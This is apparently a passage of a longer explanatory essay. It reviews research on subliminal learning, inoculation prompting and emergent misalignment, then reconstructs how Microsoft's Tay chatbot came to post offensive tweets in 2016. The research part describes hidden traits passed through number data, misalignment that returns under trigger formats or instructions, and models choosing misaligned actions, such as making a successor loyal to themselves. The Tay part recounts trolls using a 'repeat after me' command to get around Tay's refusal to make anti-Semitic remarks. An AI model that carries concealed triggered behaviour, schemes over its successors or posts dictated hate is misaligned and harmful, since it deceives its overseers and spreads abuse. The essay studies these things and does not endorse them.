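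The proof also doesn't quite cover the owl experiment, in which the teacher's weights stayed the same and only its instruction differed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love an animal shifts the model's internal activity in roughly one direction, and training on the resulting numbers produces a similar shift in the student. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote its numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, an artificial shift couldn't produce the preference, and the student didn't pick it up from the numbers either.

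#### A fragile effect

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a by-product of LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. In their open models, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with LoRA-style training. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have the same cause.

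The effect also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. The researchers then trained it on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, under a system prompt that called the model being trained ChatGPT. After training, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same system prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's usual one.

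Other work suggests that the effect isn't limited to number lists. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) produced it in eight new kinds of task, and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it often survived paraphrasing of the teacher's text. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), hidden traits can also pass to a model through the choice of which training examples to keep. These results establish that data can transmit a preference it doesn't mention, but not that this happens often outside the laboratory.

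A search of the student's training data for "owl" would find nothing. Researchers know that the numbers caused the preference because students don't acquire it when they are trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

### The same examples with a different instruction

A model can also fail to pick up something plainly in its data. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. The model then answered other questions in capitalised Spanish as well. They repeated the training with the same answers but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When tested without the instruction, the new model answered in English, still often in capitals.

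They call this inoculation prompting. It also worked when half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish answers came with the instruction, the model learned to answer in French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which leaves less error for training to correct. The arithmetic of a single update shows why this would matter. The gradient for the correct word is its predicted probability minus 1. Suppose the model gives a Spanish opening a probability of 1% when the question is in English. The gradient is then −0.99, a strong push towards Spanish. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 95%, the gradient is −0.05, about a twentieth as large. The instruction doesn't mention capital letters, so the push towards capitals remains almost as strong as before. (These probabilities are invented.)

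Two other results from Tan and colleagues support this account. Only instructions that described the behaviour had much effect, even when others looked similar. Tan and colleagues also trained a Qwen model to answer in Spanish whenever the system prompt called it Bob, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method worked less well with capital letters and the name Alice, so the account isn't complete.

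The method also reduces emergent misalignment. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples, the models still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the rate of misaligned answers for GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to 3%. The legitimate purpose given in Betley and colleagues' control probably worked in much the same way.

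#### Cheating, flattery and abuse

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same method in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a Qwen model only on programs that cheated by containing the expected answer to a test, each paired with an instruction to write code that works only on that test. Under two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before.

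Another of their experiments is closer to the usual story of trolls teaching a chatbot to be abusive. They trained a model on 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, selected for being both persuasive and abusive. Adding an instruction such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" during training made the model less abusive when they tested it without the instruction. Four of the five instructions they tried had this effect. So two companies could train the same model on the same abusive messages and get chatbots that aren't equally abusive.

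The wording of an instruction can matter a great deal. In an experiment on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it generally was at preventing it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of their tests.

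#### Behaviour that stays hidden

Inoculation often leaves the behaviour in the model. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When a question used the same unusual format as the 90, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced this to 1% or less in most training runs. But when the test also included that instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Even with the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, the model still identified as Hitler in a substantial share of answers.

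Two later studies looked at what brings such behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt is more likely to bring it back if the model's internal activity resembles its activity during the inoculated training. This resemblance predicts the effect better than similarity between the texts does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to an earlier stage of training, but all three of the related prompts it tested still increased misalignment.

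Diluting harmful data can hide its effect in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Traces of misalignment can remain after later training on harmless examples. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 such examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and got almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.4%. Testing with ordinary questions alone would not have revealed this effect.

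### Stories about AI

Pretraining data contains a lot of writing about AI, from research papers to science fiction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, all trained on about 550 billion tokens. They filtered most discussion of AI out of one model's training data and added synthetic documents to the data for two others. These documents made up about 1% of the total and described AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

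Each model then chose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, such as one where it decides whether to make its successor loyal to itself. The added documents covered the scenarios in the first column of the table but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
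| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results fit the mirror picture fairly well, although the documents described conduct rather than demonstrating it in conversation. The good stories had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to new scenarios, while the bad stories had a small effect that didn't carry over.

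Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The model with the good stories still did best. When instructed in a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, it made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model with the bad stories now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to suppress. However, when they added the bad stories only towards the end of pretraining, some of the increase in misalignment lasted.

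They trained each model only once because of the cost, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in the world. Still, the reversal is a reason not to judge a finished chatbot by the data from one stage of its training.

### Are these still effects of the training data?

Defenders of the mirror picture can rightly reply that everything described here is still an effect of training data. The researchers changed the data, or the rewards or instructions that went with it, and the behaviour changed as a result. The hostility that follows from training on insecure code or bad advice may also have a recognisable origin. Because the models' real pretraining data is secret, Vetter and colleagues instead searched a million web documents for text that activated the components responsible for misalignment. They found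 recurring stories about villains and domination. On this view, the fine-tuning examples bring out a character the model had already learned from human writing.

But when Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on those stories, the models didn't reliably become misaligned. They did when another model had rewritten the same content as questions and answers. The effect of training text therefore depends on its form as well as its subject matter.

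The reply also makes the claim much weaker. Almost everything a trained network does comes from its training data in some sense, whereas someone who says a chatbot learned a behaviour from its users is singling out one part of that data. A company might fine-tune a chatbot on its users' messages about music and then find that it insults people. The messages contain no insults, yet the experiment on unusual tastes shows that they could be the cause. Someone who only compared the messages with the output would wrongly rule them out. It is also possible to blame users' messages wrongly, because insults that resemble the users' may have come from the pretraining text.

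A resemblance between a model's behaviour and its training data is still some evidence of where the behaviour came from. In Weeks and colleagues' experiments, more abuse in the training conversations consistently meant more abusive replies. The insecure-code effect is rare outside the largest models, although Vetter and colleagues mention a reproduction of emergent misalignment in models with fewer than a billion weights. If a small chatbot starts insulting people after training on thousands of insults, those insults are the obvious first explanation. That inference is weaker for a large model that has gone through several stages of training, especially if nobody knows what instructions accompanied the examples.

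## What is on record about Tay?

Without Tay's logs, the public has only the tweets that people copied before Microsoft deleted them, some threads on the message board 4chan, many news reports and a few statements from the company.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay's first tweet was a drawn-out "hello world", and its last was "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, an entry in an encyclopedia of internet culture, gives 8:14 am for the first tweet but no time zone. A Nigerian report, TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016), gives 1:14 pm. Nigeria was five hours ahead of the eastern United States, so both times fit 8:14 am Eastern. Twitter builds the time of posting into each tweet's ID number, and the first tweet's ID confirms 8:14 am Eastern on 23 March. The last tweet's ID gives 12:20 am on 24 March, just over 16 hours later.

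The most detailed account of the trolling is in Exploring Possibility Space (2016), the blog of Russell Thomas, a doctoral student at George Mason University. According to Thomas, the first thread about Tay appeared at 11:00 am on /pol/, a 4chan board whose members enjoy trolling. At about 4:50 pm, a Twitter user stumbled on the echo command, "repeat after me". At 4:55 pm, someone posted instructions and a demonstration on /pol/.

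Thomas doesn't state the time zone for these events, but it is very probably Pacific, so the table converts his times on that basis. He marked several updates to the same post as Pacific time, and Know Your Meme puts the 4chan thread at about 2 pm Eastern, which is 11 am Pacific.

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March, 8:14 am | Tay posts its first tweet |
| About 2 pm | A thread about Tay opens on /pol/ |
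| About 7:50 pm | A Twitter user discovers the echo command |
| About 7:55 pm | Instructions for using it appear on /pol/ |
| 24 March, 12:20 am | Tay posts its last tweet |
| Morning of 24 March | Microsoft deletes offensive tweets and issues its first statement |
| 25 March | Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologises in a blog post |
| 30 March, shortly after 3 am | Tay returns by accident for about 15 minutes |

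If the conversion is right, Tay had been running for more than eleven and a half hours when the instructions appeared, and it ran for less than four and a half hours afterwards. Members of /pol/ had been trolling Tay since the afternoon. Thomas saw no sign that they knew how it worked, and he thought their efforts in the first few hours had not corrupted it. Offensive tweets from before 7:55 pm can't have resulted from the instructions on /pol/, although somebody may have used the command earlier without telling anyone.

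Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). That is about 100 a minute. It also chatted on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe and in private messages on Twitter. Outsiders have seen those conversations only where a user published them.

Tay failed in a different way when it was accidentally reactivated. Meyer (2016) reports in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* that it repeated "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Thomas counted over 4,200 tweets and believed the account had been hacked, according to The Loop's *Microsoft’s troubled AI chatbot briefly hacked this morning, then shut down* (2016). Microsoft said it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech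 For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return*. Thomas also noticed that the new tweets didn't resemble the old ones in style or structure, so they do little to explain the first day.

### What Tay posted

Many of Tay's tweets were harmless and slightly incoherent. It asked the reporter for NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) whether "Gluten Free" was a human religion. In Ftrain's *Meet Tay*, Tay answered a question about which database it used with "Talking with humans is my only way to learn". This reply isn't reliable evidence about Tay's design, because a chatbot's remarks about itself are only more output, and Microsoft staff could have written the line in advance. No published account counts the offensive tweets, so their share of the 96,000 is unknown.

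#### Text repeated on command

Davi Ottenheimer was among the first to point out the echo command. *Repeat After Me*, on his security blog flyingpenguin, describes the usual sequence. A user wrote "repeat after me", Tay replied that it would do its best, the user supplied something offensive, and Tay posted it.

According to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, a user tried to get an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay, which declined to comment on such matters. The same user then succeeded by using the "repeat after me" command. A tweet calling for genocide also appears to have come from a request to repeat it, according to Business Insider's *Microsoft deletes racist, genocidal tweets from AI chatbot Tay* (2016).

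Accounts differ on whether Microsoft meant the public to use the command. BuzzFeed News called it a game, while Thomas called it an undocumented feature. The Next Web's (2016) list of things Tay could do on request includes telling jokes, playing games, commenting on photos and reading horoscopes, but not repeating text.

#### Captions on users' photos

Tay could also draw a circle around a face in a photo and post a message over it. When a user sent a picture of Hitler, it replied with "swag alert" and a line about having had swagger since before the internet. The words would have been harmless over most other photos. Tay added this praise to a picture the user supplied, so it wasn't repeating the user's words.

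#### Offensive answers without the command

When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that "it was made up". When another asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." According to The Verge, the Gervais answer came in an otherwise unremarkable conversation.

Tay also contradicted itself. The Verge found tweets that called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", and another that read "i love feminism now". When messages referred to the television personality Caitlyn Jenner by her former name, Bruce Jenner, Tay's replies ranged from calling her a "hero" to denying that she was a real woman. The Verge said that nobody had asked Tay to repeat these remarks about Jenner.

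The published reports don't show what the user had written before some of Tay's most widely quoted tweets. One of these tweets claimed that "Bush did 9/11" and went on to praise Hitler and Donald Trump. Another was a sexist insult aimed at the game developer Zoe Quinn, who had been a target of Gamergate, a controversy over sexism in the gaming industry. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reported that another user had prompted the insult, but not how.

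#### Near-identical replies and blocked topics

Some users tried to get Tay to support Gamergate, and it answered one of them, "i think i do". Later it sent several people almost the same reply: "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly." The Washington Post took this as a sign that Microsoft's staff had begun to correct the bot. Thomas thought the reply came from a hand-written rule against trolls. Both explanations are inferences from the repetition. The published examples date from 23 March, so if staff did intervene, they did so before the shutdown.

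According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay also had prepared responses on some sensitive political subjects, such as the 2014 death of Eric Garner, whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold. Business Insider's statement that Tay clearly had no filters on its words is therefore at least too strong. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that the bot had some filters for vulgarity and similar language, but no protection against people determined to corrupt it.

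### Threads and screenshots

Someone taking a screenshot of Tay's reply could leave out the user's message, which appears above the reply in the Twitter thread. Ottenheimer reports that trolls often captured just the last step of a "repeat after me" exchange.

Microsoft had deleted most of Tay's tweets by the afternoon of 24 March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016). The Verge had updated its story to report the deletions by 6:50 am Eastern that day. Snopes noted that the account was private by 31 March, which hid the remaining tweets. An editor on *Talk:Tay (chatbot)* (2016), the discussion page for Wikipedia's article, looked for a full transcript on 25 March and concluded that probably none existed. That is one volunteer's opinion, but no complete archive has turned up in the published accounts since.

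| Tweet | What is public about the user's message | How the tweet survives |
|---|---|---|
| Dictated text | "Repeat after me", followed by the text | Threads that Ottenheimer and Thomas examined, and samples they published |
| Ricky Gervais | The full question | Thomas's image of the thread from Google's cache, and quotations in the press |
| The Holocaust | The full question | A screenshot that includes the question |
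| Caitlyn Jenner | Jenner's former name | A screenshot taken by The Washington Post, and quotations in The Verge |
| Gamergate | The topic | The text of individual tweets in The Washington Post |
| "Bush did 9/11" | Nothing | Screenshots and quotations |
| Insult to Zoe Quinn | That another user prompted it | Quinn's own screenshot |
| Eric Garner | The topic | A description only |

The Gervais answer is the best-documented offensive tweet that Tay posted without a "repeat after me" command. Thomas looked it up because Business Insider had reported that only some of the offensive tweets came from requests to repeat. He objected that the outlet's images seemed to come from trolls' posts on social media and might have left out the command. The cached thread showed that Tay had not been told to repeat this tweet, and he accepted that.

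The Holocaust answer is less secure evidence because its timing is uncertain, although the screenshot includes the question. It is stamped 10:25 pm on 23 March, but Twitter displays times in the viewer's own time zone. If the viewer was in New York, Tay posted the answer two and a half hours after the instructions appeared on /pol/. If the viewer was in London, Tay posted it at 6:25 pm New York time, before anyone had announced the command. The viewer can't have been in California, because Tay had stopped tweeting before 10:25 pm there.

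The number of offensive tweets that were dictated is also uncertain, and neither Ottenheimer nor The Verge published a count. Ottenheimer says he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation was almost always the cause of the objectionable ones, but he published only a small sample, which he calls non-random. The Verge, which searched Tay's tweets while many were still online, wrote more cautiously that "many" of the nastiest came from Tay copying users.

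The evidence is thinnest on whether things some users said to Tay later showed up in its replies to others. Know Your Meme asserts that Tay began raising /pol/'s favourite themes with people who hadn't mentioned them, but its only support is an image posted on 4chan. Thomas at first believed that Tay reused dictated text in later replies, but he withdrew the claim the same day after searching for examples and finding none.

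### What Microsoft said

Microsoft's best-known claim about Tay, that it gets smarter the more people chat with it, is usually quoted without its ending. According to Snopes, the sentence on Tay's website continues "so the experience can be more personalized for you". Ingram and NPR both left this out. In the full sentence, Microsoft promises that Tay will adapt to the person it is talking to, which doesn't require one user's messages to affect Tay's replies to another.

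Other reports from the launch fit this narrower reading. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016) reported that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* reported that it could track a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status and build a simple profile. Users could delete the profile, but Microsoft might keep anonymised conversations for up to a year. Kati London, a Microsoft researcher, told BuzzFeed News that Tay would get smarter about speaking to "you" in a more relevant way. When the reporter asked how, she called it "part of the special sauce".

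Microsoft also used "learning" to describe what its own staff were doing. "We're learning from this as we go," a company representative told Slate (2016) on launch day. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that Microsoft would develop the experience based on what it saw in people's chats. In both remarks, Microsoft's staff study the conversations and then presumably change the bot.

According to the website, Microsoft had built Tay by "mining relevant public data" and by using AI and material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. The main pre-launch source was anonymised public data, which the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered", according to the passage quoted by BetaNews. Microsoft didn't identify the data there or explain how the staff's lines and the AI worked together. It also declined to tell NPR how it had written the algorithm.

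Once the offensive tweets became news, the company's explanation changed within two days.

| Date | Statement | Microsoft's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | First press statement | "As it learns", Tay gives some inappropriate responses, which are "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it" |
| 24 March | Second press statement | "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" |
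| 25 March | Peter Lee's blog post | "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" exploited a vulnerability |

The first statement attributes the tweets to learning. The second doesn't mention learning, and "commenting skills" could mean Tay's replies in general or its captions on photos. Lee's post describes the incident more as a security breach. He apologised, wrote that Microsoft had implemented "a lot of filtering" and tested Tay under a variety of conditions, and admitted a "critical oversight" for this specific attack.

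Lee still referred to learning. In a passage reproduced by Neowin, he explained that Microsoft had expected "to learn more and for the AI to get better and better" through contact with more people. He also wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people". The first remark describes a plan and the second is about AI systems in general, so neither establishes that Tay had changed because of its users' messages by the time it went offline.

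Lee never identified the vulnerability. Readers have generally assumed it was the echo command, which is a reasonable guess, but he didn't mention the command. He also didn't explain how Tay composed its replies, whether users' messages changed anything that lasted beyond a conversation, or which tweets resulted from the attack. An attack through the echo command wouldn't explain the Gervais answer, and Lee didn't explain it separately.

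Some evidence supports the word "coordinated". The first /pol/ thread received 315 replies, and another member of the board posted working instructions within about five minutes of the command's discovery. According to a 2019 article in the AI Incident Database, the original post urged users to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and anti-Semitic language. But Thomas described the early trolling as essentially random, which suggests less planning, at least in the afternoon.

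Later comments from Microsoft's leaders added no technical detail. At an event in March 2016, chief executive Satya Nadella said the company wanted technology that gets "the best of humanity, not the worst". In a 2023 interview, chief technology officer Kevin Scott called Tay one of the events that made Microsoft take AI safety and ethics seriously. Both remarks appear in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023). Lili Cheng, who ran a Microsoft Research group that worked on bots, discussed Tay on a podcast in September 2016. The podcast's summary in *Lili Cheng on bot personalities* (Bruner, 2016) mentions the bot's "fate and significance" but not how it worked.

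## Was Tay a deep learning system?

Microsoft never published Tay's design, so nobody outside the company knows for certain whether a neural network wrote its tweets. The best guide is XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in May 2014 and later described in detail. In his apology, Lee named XiaoIce as the inspiration for Tay, and press reports called the two similar or treated XiaoIce as Tay's basis. If Tay worked as XiaoIce did in early 2016, it found most of its replies by searching stored text, and deep learning mainly helped it choose among them and handle photos. This is probably the best guess, but it is inferred from a related product, and some evidence suggests otherwise.

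### How XiaoIce produces a reply

The fullest account comes from a team at Microsoft, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, a paper they revised in 2019. When a user sends a message, XiaoIce goes through these steps:

1. A dialogue manager decides which part of the system should answer. XiaoIce has 230 skills, such as giving the weather or reciting tongue twisters, and triggers that activate them. Some triggers are hand-written rules that look for keywords, and others are trained models. Ordinary text goes to Core Chat, which handles general conversation.
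2. The system rewrites the message so that it makes sense on its own. If the conversation is about a singer called Ashin, "I don't like him" becomes "I don't like Ashin".
3. Core Chat collects possible replies. It searches a database of past exchanges for up to 400, and a neural network writes up to 20 more. A second database, of sentences from lectures and news reports, supplies up to another 400.
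4. A ranker scores all the candidates, and the system picks one at random from those that score above a threshold.
5. If no candidate is good enough, or if the message contains something improper, XiaoIce uses a line that its editors wrote in advance, such as "let us talk about something else".

The database of exchanges pairs each message with the reply that followed it. Microsoft first collected pairs from social networks, forums and news comments. After the launch it added XiaoIce's conversations with its users, more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. A filter removes pairs that contain personal information or inappropriate content, or that don't suit XiaoIce's character. At the time of the paper, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations.

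The network that writes new replies is a recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time and carries a list of numbers forward as a kind of memory. It learned from the same pairs by predicting the next word. The ranker is instead a collection of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It ranks candidates by how well they fit the message, the conversation so far and XiaoIce's character. Some of the scores it uses come from deep networks.

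### When the neural generator arrived

Zhou and colleagues write that XiaoIce started as a system for small talk built on a retrieval engine. According to their history of its six generations, Core Chat used retrieval in the first, from May 2014, and the fifth added the neural generator in August 2017, which was 17 months after Tay's launch. The module that rewrites messages in step 2 followed in July 2018.

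Zhou and colleagues also tested how much the neural generator contributed. They compared a version that only searched the database of exchanges, one that only used the neural generator, and a hybrid. Three judges rated each reply from 0 (likely to end the conversation) to 2 (likely to carry it forward).

| Source of candidate replies | Average rating | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
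| Retrieval | 0.87 | 35.0% | 42.9% | 22.1% |
| Neural generator | 0.40 | 66.6% | 27.3% | 6.1% |
| Both | 1.09 | 23.1% | 44.6% | 32.3% |

By itself, the neural generator did less than half as well as retrieval, and two thirds of its replies got the lowest rating. It was useful as a supplement because it could answer messages when the database had no suitable reply. A team preparing a public chatbot for early 2016 therefore had good reason to prefer retrieval. But even the retrieval version used deep learning, in the ranker that all three versions shared.

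Rinna, the Japanese version of XiaoIce, is closer to Tay in time. The news site SoraNews24 (2016) called it "more or less the same artificial intelligence" as Tay, though Microsoft didn't publish a comparison. In March 2016, the month Tay launched, Microsoft's Japanese team published a technical description of Rinna. *りんな* ("Rinna"; Wu, Ito and colleagues, 2016) describes a chatbot that looked for the stored exchange most similar to the user's message and returned its reply. The chatbot also had a generator, which treated the message as a sentence in one language and the reply as its translation. The team modelled this on statistical machine translation, which normally relied on counts of which phrases go together and didn't use a neural network to write the sentence.

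One of Rinna's developers later gave a similar account. In *一般ユーザとの雑談会話のための AI チャットボット* ("AI chatbots for casual conversation with general users"), 沢田 (2021) first describes a search engine that finds replies in a large index and a model that reorders them, then presents deep-learning generation as a technique that Microsoft added as the field advanced.

### How a troll's line could reach a stranger

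A retrieval system can pick up a user's words without any training. Suppose a chatbot asks a troll, "What do you think of Mondays?", and the troll answers, "Mondays are a hoax." The system saves the bot's question as the message and the troll's answer as the reply. An hour later, a stranger asks the bot, "What do you think about Mondays?"

The system now compares the stranger's question with the stored messages. A simple way is to divide the number of words that two messages share by the number of different words in the two combined.

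| Stored message | Stored reply | Shared words ÷ all different words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What do you think of Mondays?" | "Mondays are a hoax." | 5 ÷ 7 | 0.71 |
| "Do you like Mondays?" | "Not before coffee." | 3 ÷ 7 | 0.43 |
| "Do you like jazz?" | "Only live." | 2 ÷ 8 | 0.25 |

The bot posts the highest-scoring reply, which tells the stranger that Mondays are a hoax. The troll's message added one row to the database but changed none of the system's weights. The message is a cause of this reply by the counterfactual test, because without that row the stranger would have got "Not before coffee."

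XiaoIce uses more elaborate measures of similarity and picks at random among the candidate replies that pass a threshold, so a group of trolls can influence it more than one troll can. If ten candidates pass and trolls wrote six of them, the bot will post a troll's line about 60% of the time. A retrieval system can therefore reproduce the frequencies in its data, much as a model trained to predict the next word does.

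Chatbots worked like this long before Tay. Cleverbot, which the British programmer Rollo Carpenter launched in 2008, searches its saved conversations for a point where it said something similar to what the user has just typed, then answers with what a person replied at that point. Its users are in effect talking to earlier users, although its makers have reported using only 3% to 4% of the exchanges they had collected. SimSimi, a Korean chatbot from 2002, also lets users teach it replies directly. Zhou and colleagues name SimSimi as an influence on XiaoIce's design.

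#### What this would require of Tay

A stored line can explain one of Tay's tweets only if Tay saved its users' lines as possible replies. Zhou and colleagues report that XiaoIce reuses its past conversations, but they don't specify whether it reuses its users' lines or only its own. If a bot reuses only its own lines, a troll has to make it say something before that line can enter the database. Tay's echo command would have made that easy.

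To repeat a troll's line to a stranger, Tay would also have needed new exchanges to become searchable within hours, because it ran for only 16 hours. The XiaoIce paper doesn't say how soon a new conversation enters the index. Any filter on the stored lines would also have had to miss the offensive ones. No one outside Microsoft knows whether Tay met any of these conditions.

The little evidence available counts weakly against this explanation. Thomas found no cases of Tay reusing dictated text. Wu and colleagues state that everything Rinna wrote derived from public websites, so it apparently didn't reuse its users' lines either.

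The press nevertheless told much the same story about Rinna as about Tay. SoraNews24 reported that Rinna had been "learning through her interactions with Japanese users" and had become obsessed with anime. If Wu and colleagues' description is accurate, the anime talk more likely came from a database of ordinary Japanese web text. Reporters could have made the same mistake about Tay, because a bot that draws on what people write online will sound like its users whether or not it stores what they tell it.

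### Two unverified claims about Tay's code

In the days after the shutdown, two more specific claims about Tay's design appeared on Thomas's blog. They have not been confirmed, but both are consistent with Tay relying little on deep learning.

#### The ALICE library

The first claim concerns ALICE, an older chatbot whose rules anyone could download and reuse. In *History of Alice*, ALICE's creator, Wallace, describes AIML, the language its rules are written in, as a tool for building "stimulus-response" chat robots. Each rule pairs a pattern with a response. For example, a rule can match "repeat this" followed by any text and reply with that text. ALICE had more than 40,000 such rules, compared with about 200 in ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s.

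A reader told Thomas that AIML bots used to have a similar feature. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he reported finding rules for "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in a copy of an ALICE rule set from 2001. He inferred that Tay used ALICE or a similar library and that Microsoft had forgotten to remove the rule.

His own test results fit this poorly. When he typed "repeat after me" into an online version of ALICE, it answered only with three dots. In the 2001 rule set, the response to the same phrase was a refusal to play word games. So neither version would have responded as Tay did when its users typed that phrase. Only "repeat this" made ALICE echo the user's text, and the text it echoed came from the same message, whereas Tay repeated the user's next message.

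Thomas's evidence shows that chatbot programmers had written echo rules before. Such a rule takes only a few lines of code, so Microsoft wouldn't have needed to borrow one. Thomas had acknowledged in his previous post that he had no access to Tay's code, but Ottenheimer, on flyingpenguin, soon quoted the inference and called it "scientific proof" that AI was not to blame.

Even so, Tay probably contained some hand-written rules. Its near-identical replies about Gamergate and its prepared responses on Eric Garner look rule-based, and XiaoIce had both rule-based triggers and lines written by editors. But we can't tell from this which library Microsoft used, if any.

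#### The anonymous comment

The other claim comes from an anonymous reader of Exploring Possibility Space (2016), who said they had worked on an early version of Tay at Microsoft Research and had left over the project's direction. The reader said that Tay had nothing to do with AI and was simply a search engine, and compared its offensive tweets to people manipulating Google into showing an offensive result.

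The description fits what Microsoft later published about XiaoIce, which makes it somewhat plausible. But Microsoft's Japanese team had just published a similar description of Rinna, so an outsider could have guessed that XiaoIce used retrieval. Nobody has established who wrote the comment, and even a real former employee who left early might not have known how the finished version worked. Even if the comment were true, it wouldn't settle whether Tay was a deep learning system, because a search engine can use deep learning to rank its results.

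### The case for deep learning

A chatbot can use deep learning without having a neural network choose its words, as Rinna did. Its developers trained a small recurrent network to convert messages and replies into lists of numbers. For each message, the training data included the real reply and a wrong one from an unrelated exchange. Training adjusted the network's weights so that the message's list became more similar to the real reply's list than to the wrong one's. Rinna's ranker used this similarity score as one of four kinds of information.

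If Tay had such a ranker, it was a deep learning system in a limited sense. The network's weights would help explain why a stored line ranked highly as an answer to a particular question, but the words would come from whoever wrote the line. Training on friendly conversations wouldn't necessarily make the network avoid an insult, because its task is to find replies that fit.

Tay's photo captions are another likely use of deep learning. XiaoIce gained its image features in August 2015, seven months before Tay's launch. In the version that Zhou and colleagues describe, a deep network converts the user's picture into a list of numbers, and the system finds up to three similar pictures in a database. People's comments on those pictures become candidate replies, along with comments composed by a generator. If Tay worked similarly, a neural network may have processed the picture of Hitler, and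 the words "swag alert" may have come from a stored comment on someone else's photo. In *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning blogger Smerity (2016) thought Tay chose its captions from a few fixed phrases. That would make it easy for a troll to find a picture for which the praise was offensive.

The best evidence that a neural network could have composed Tay's text is Microsoft's own research. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) appeared in the month of Tay's launch and presented recurrent networks that write replies from scratch. It compared them with a network trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation, the kind of public data that Tay's makers might have used. One of the researchers, Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft Research, later co-wrote the XiaoIce paper.

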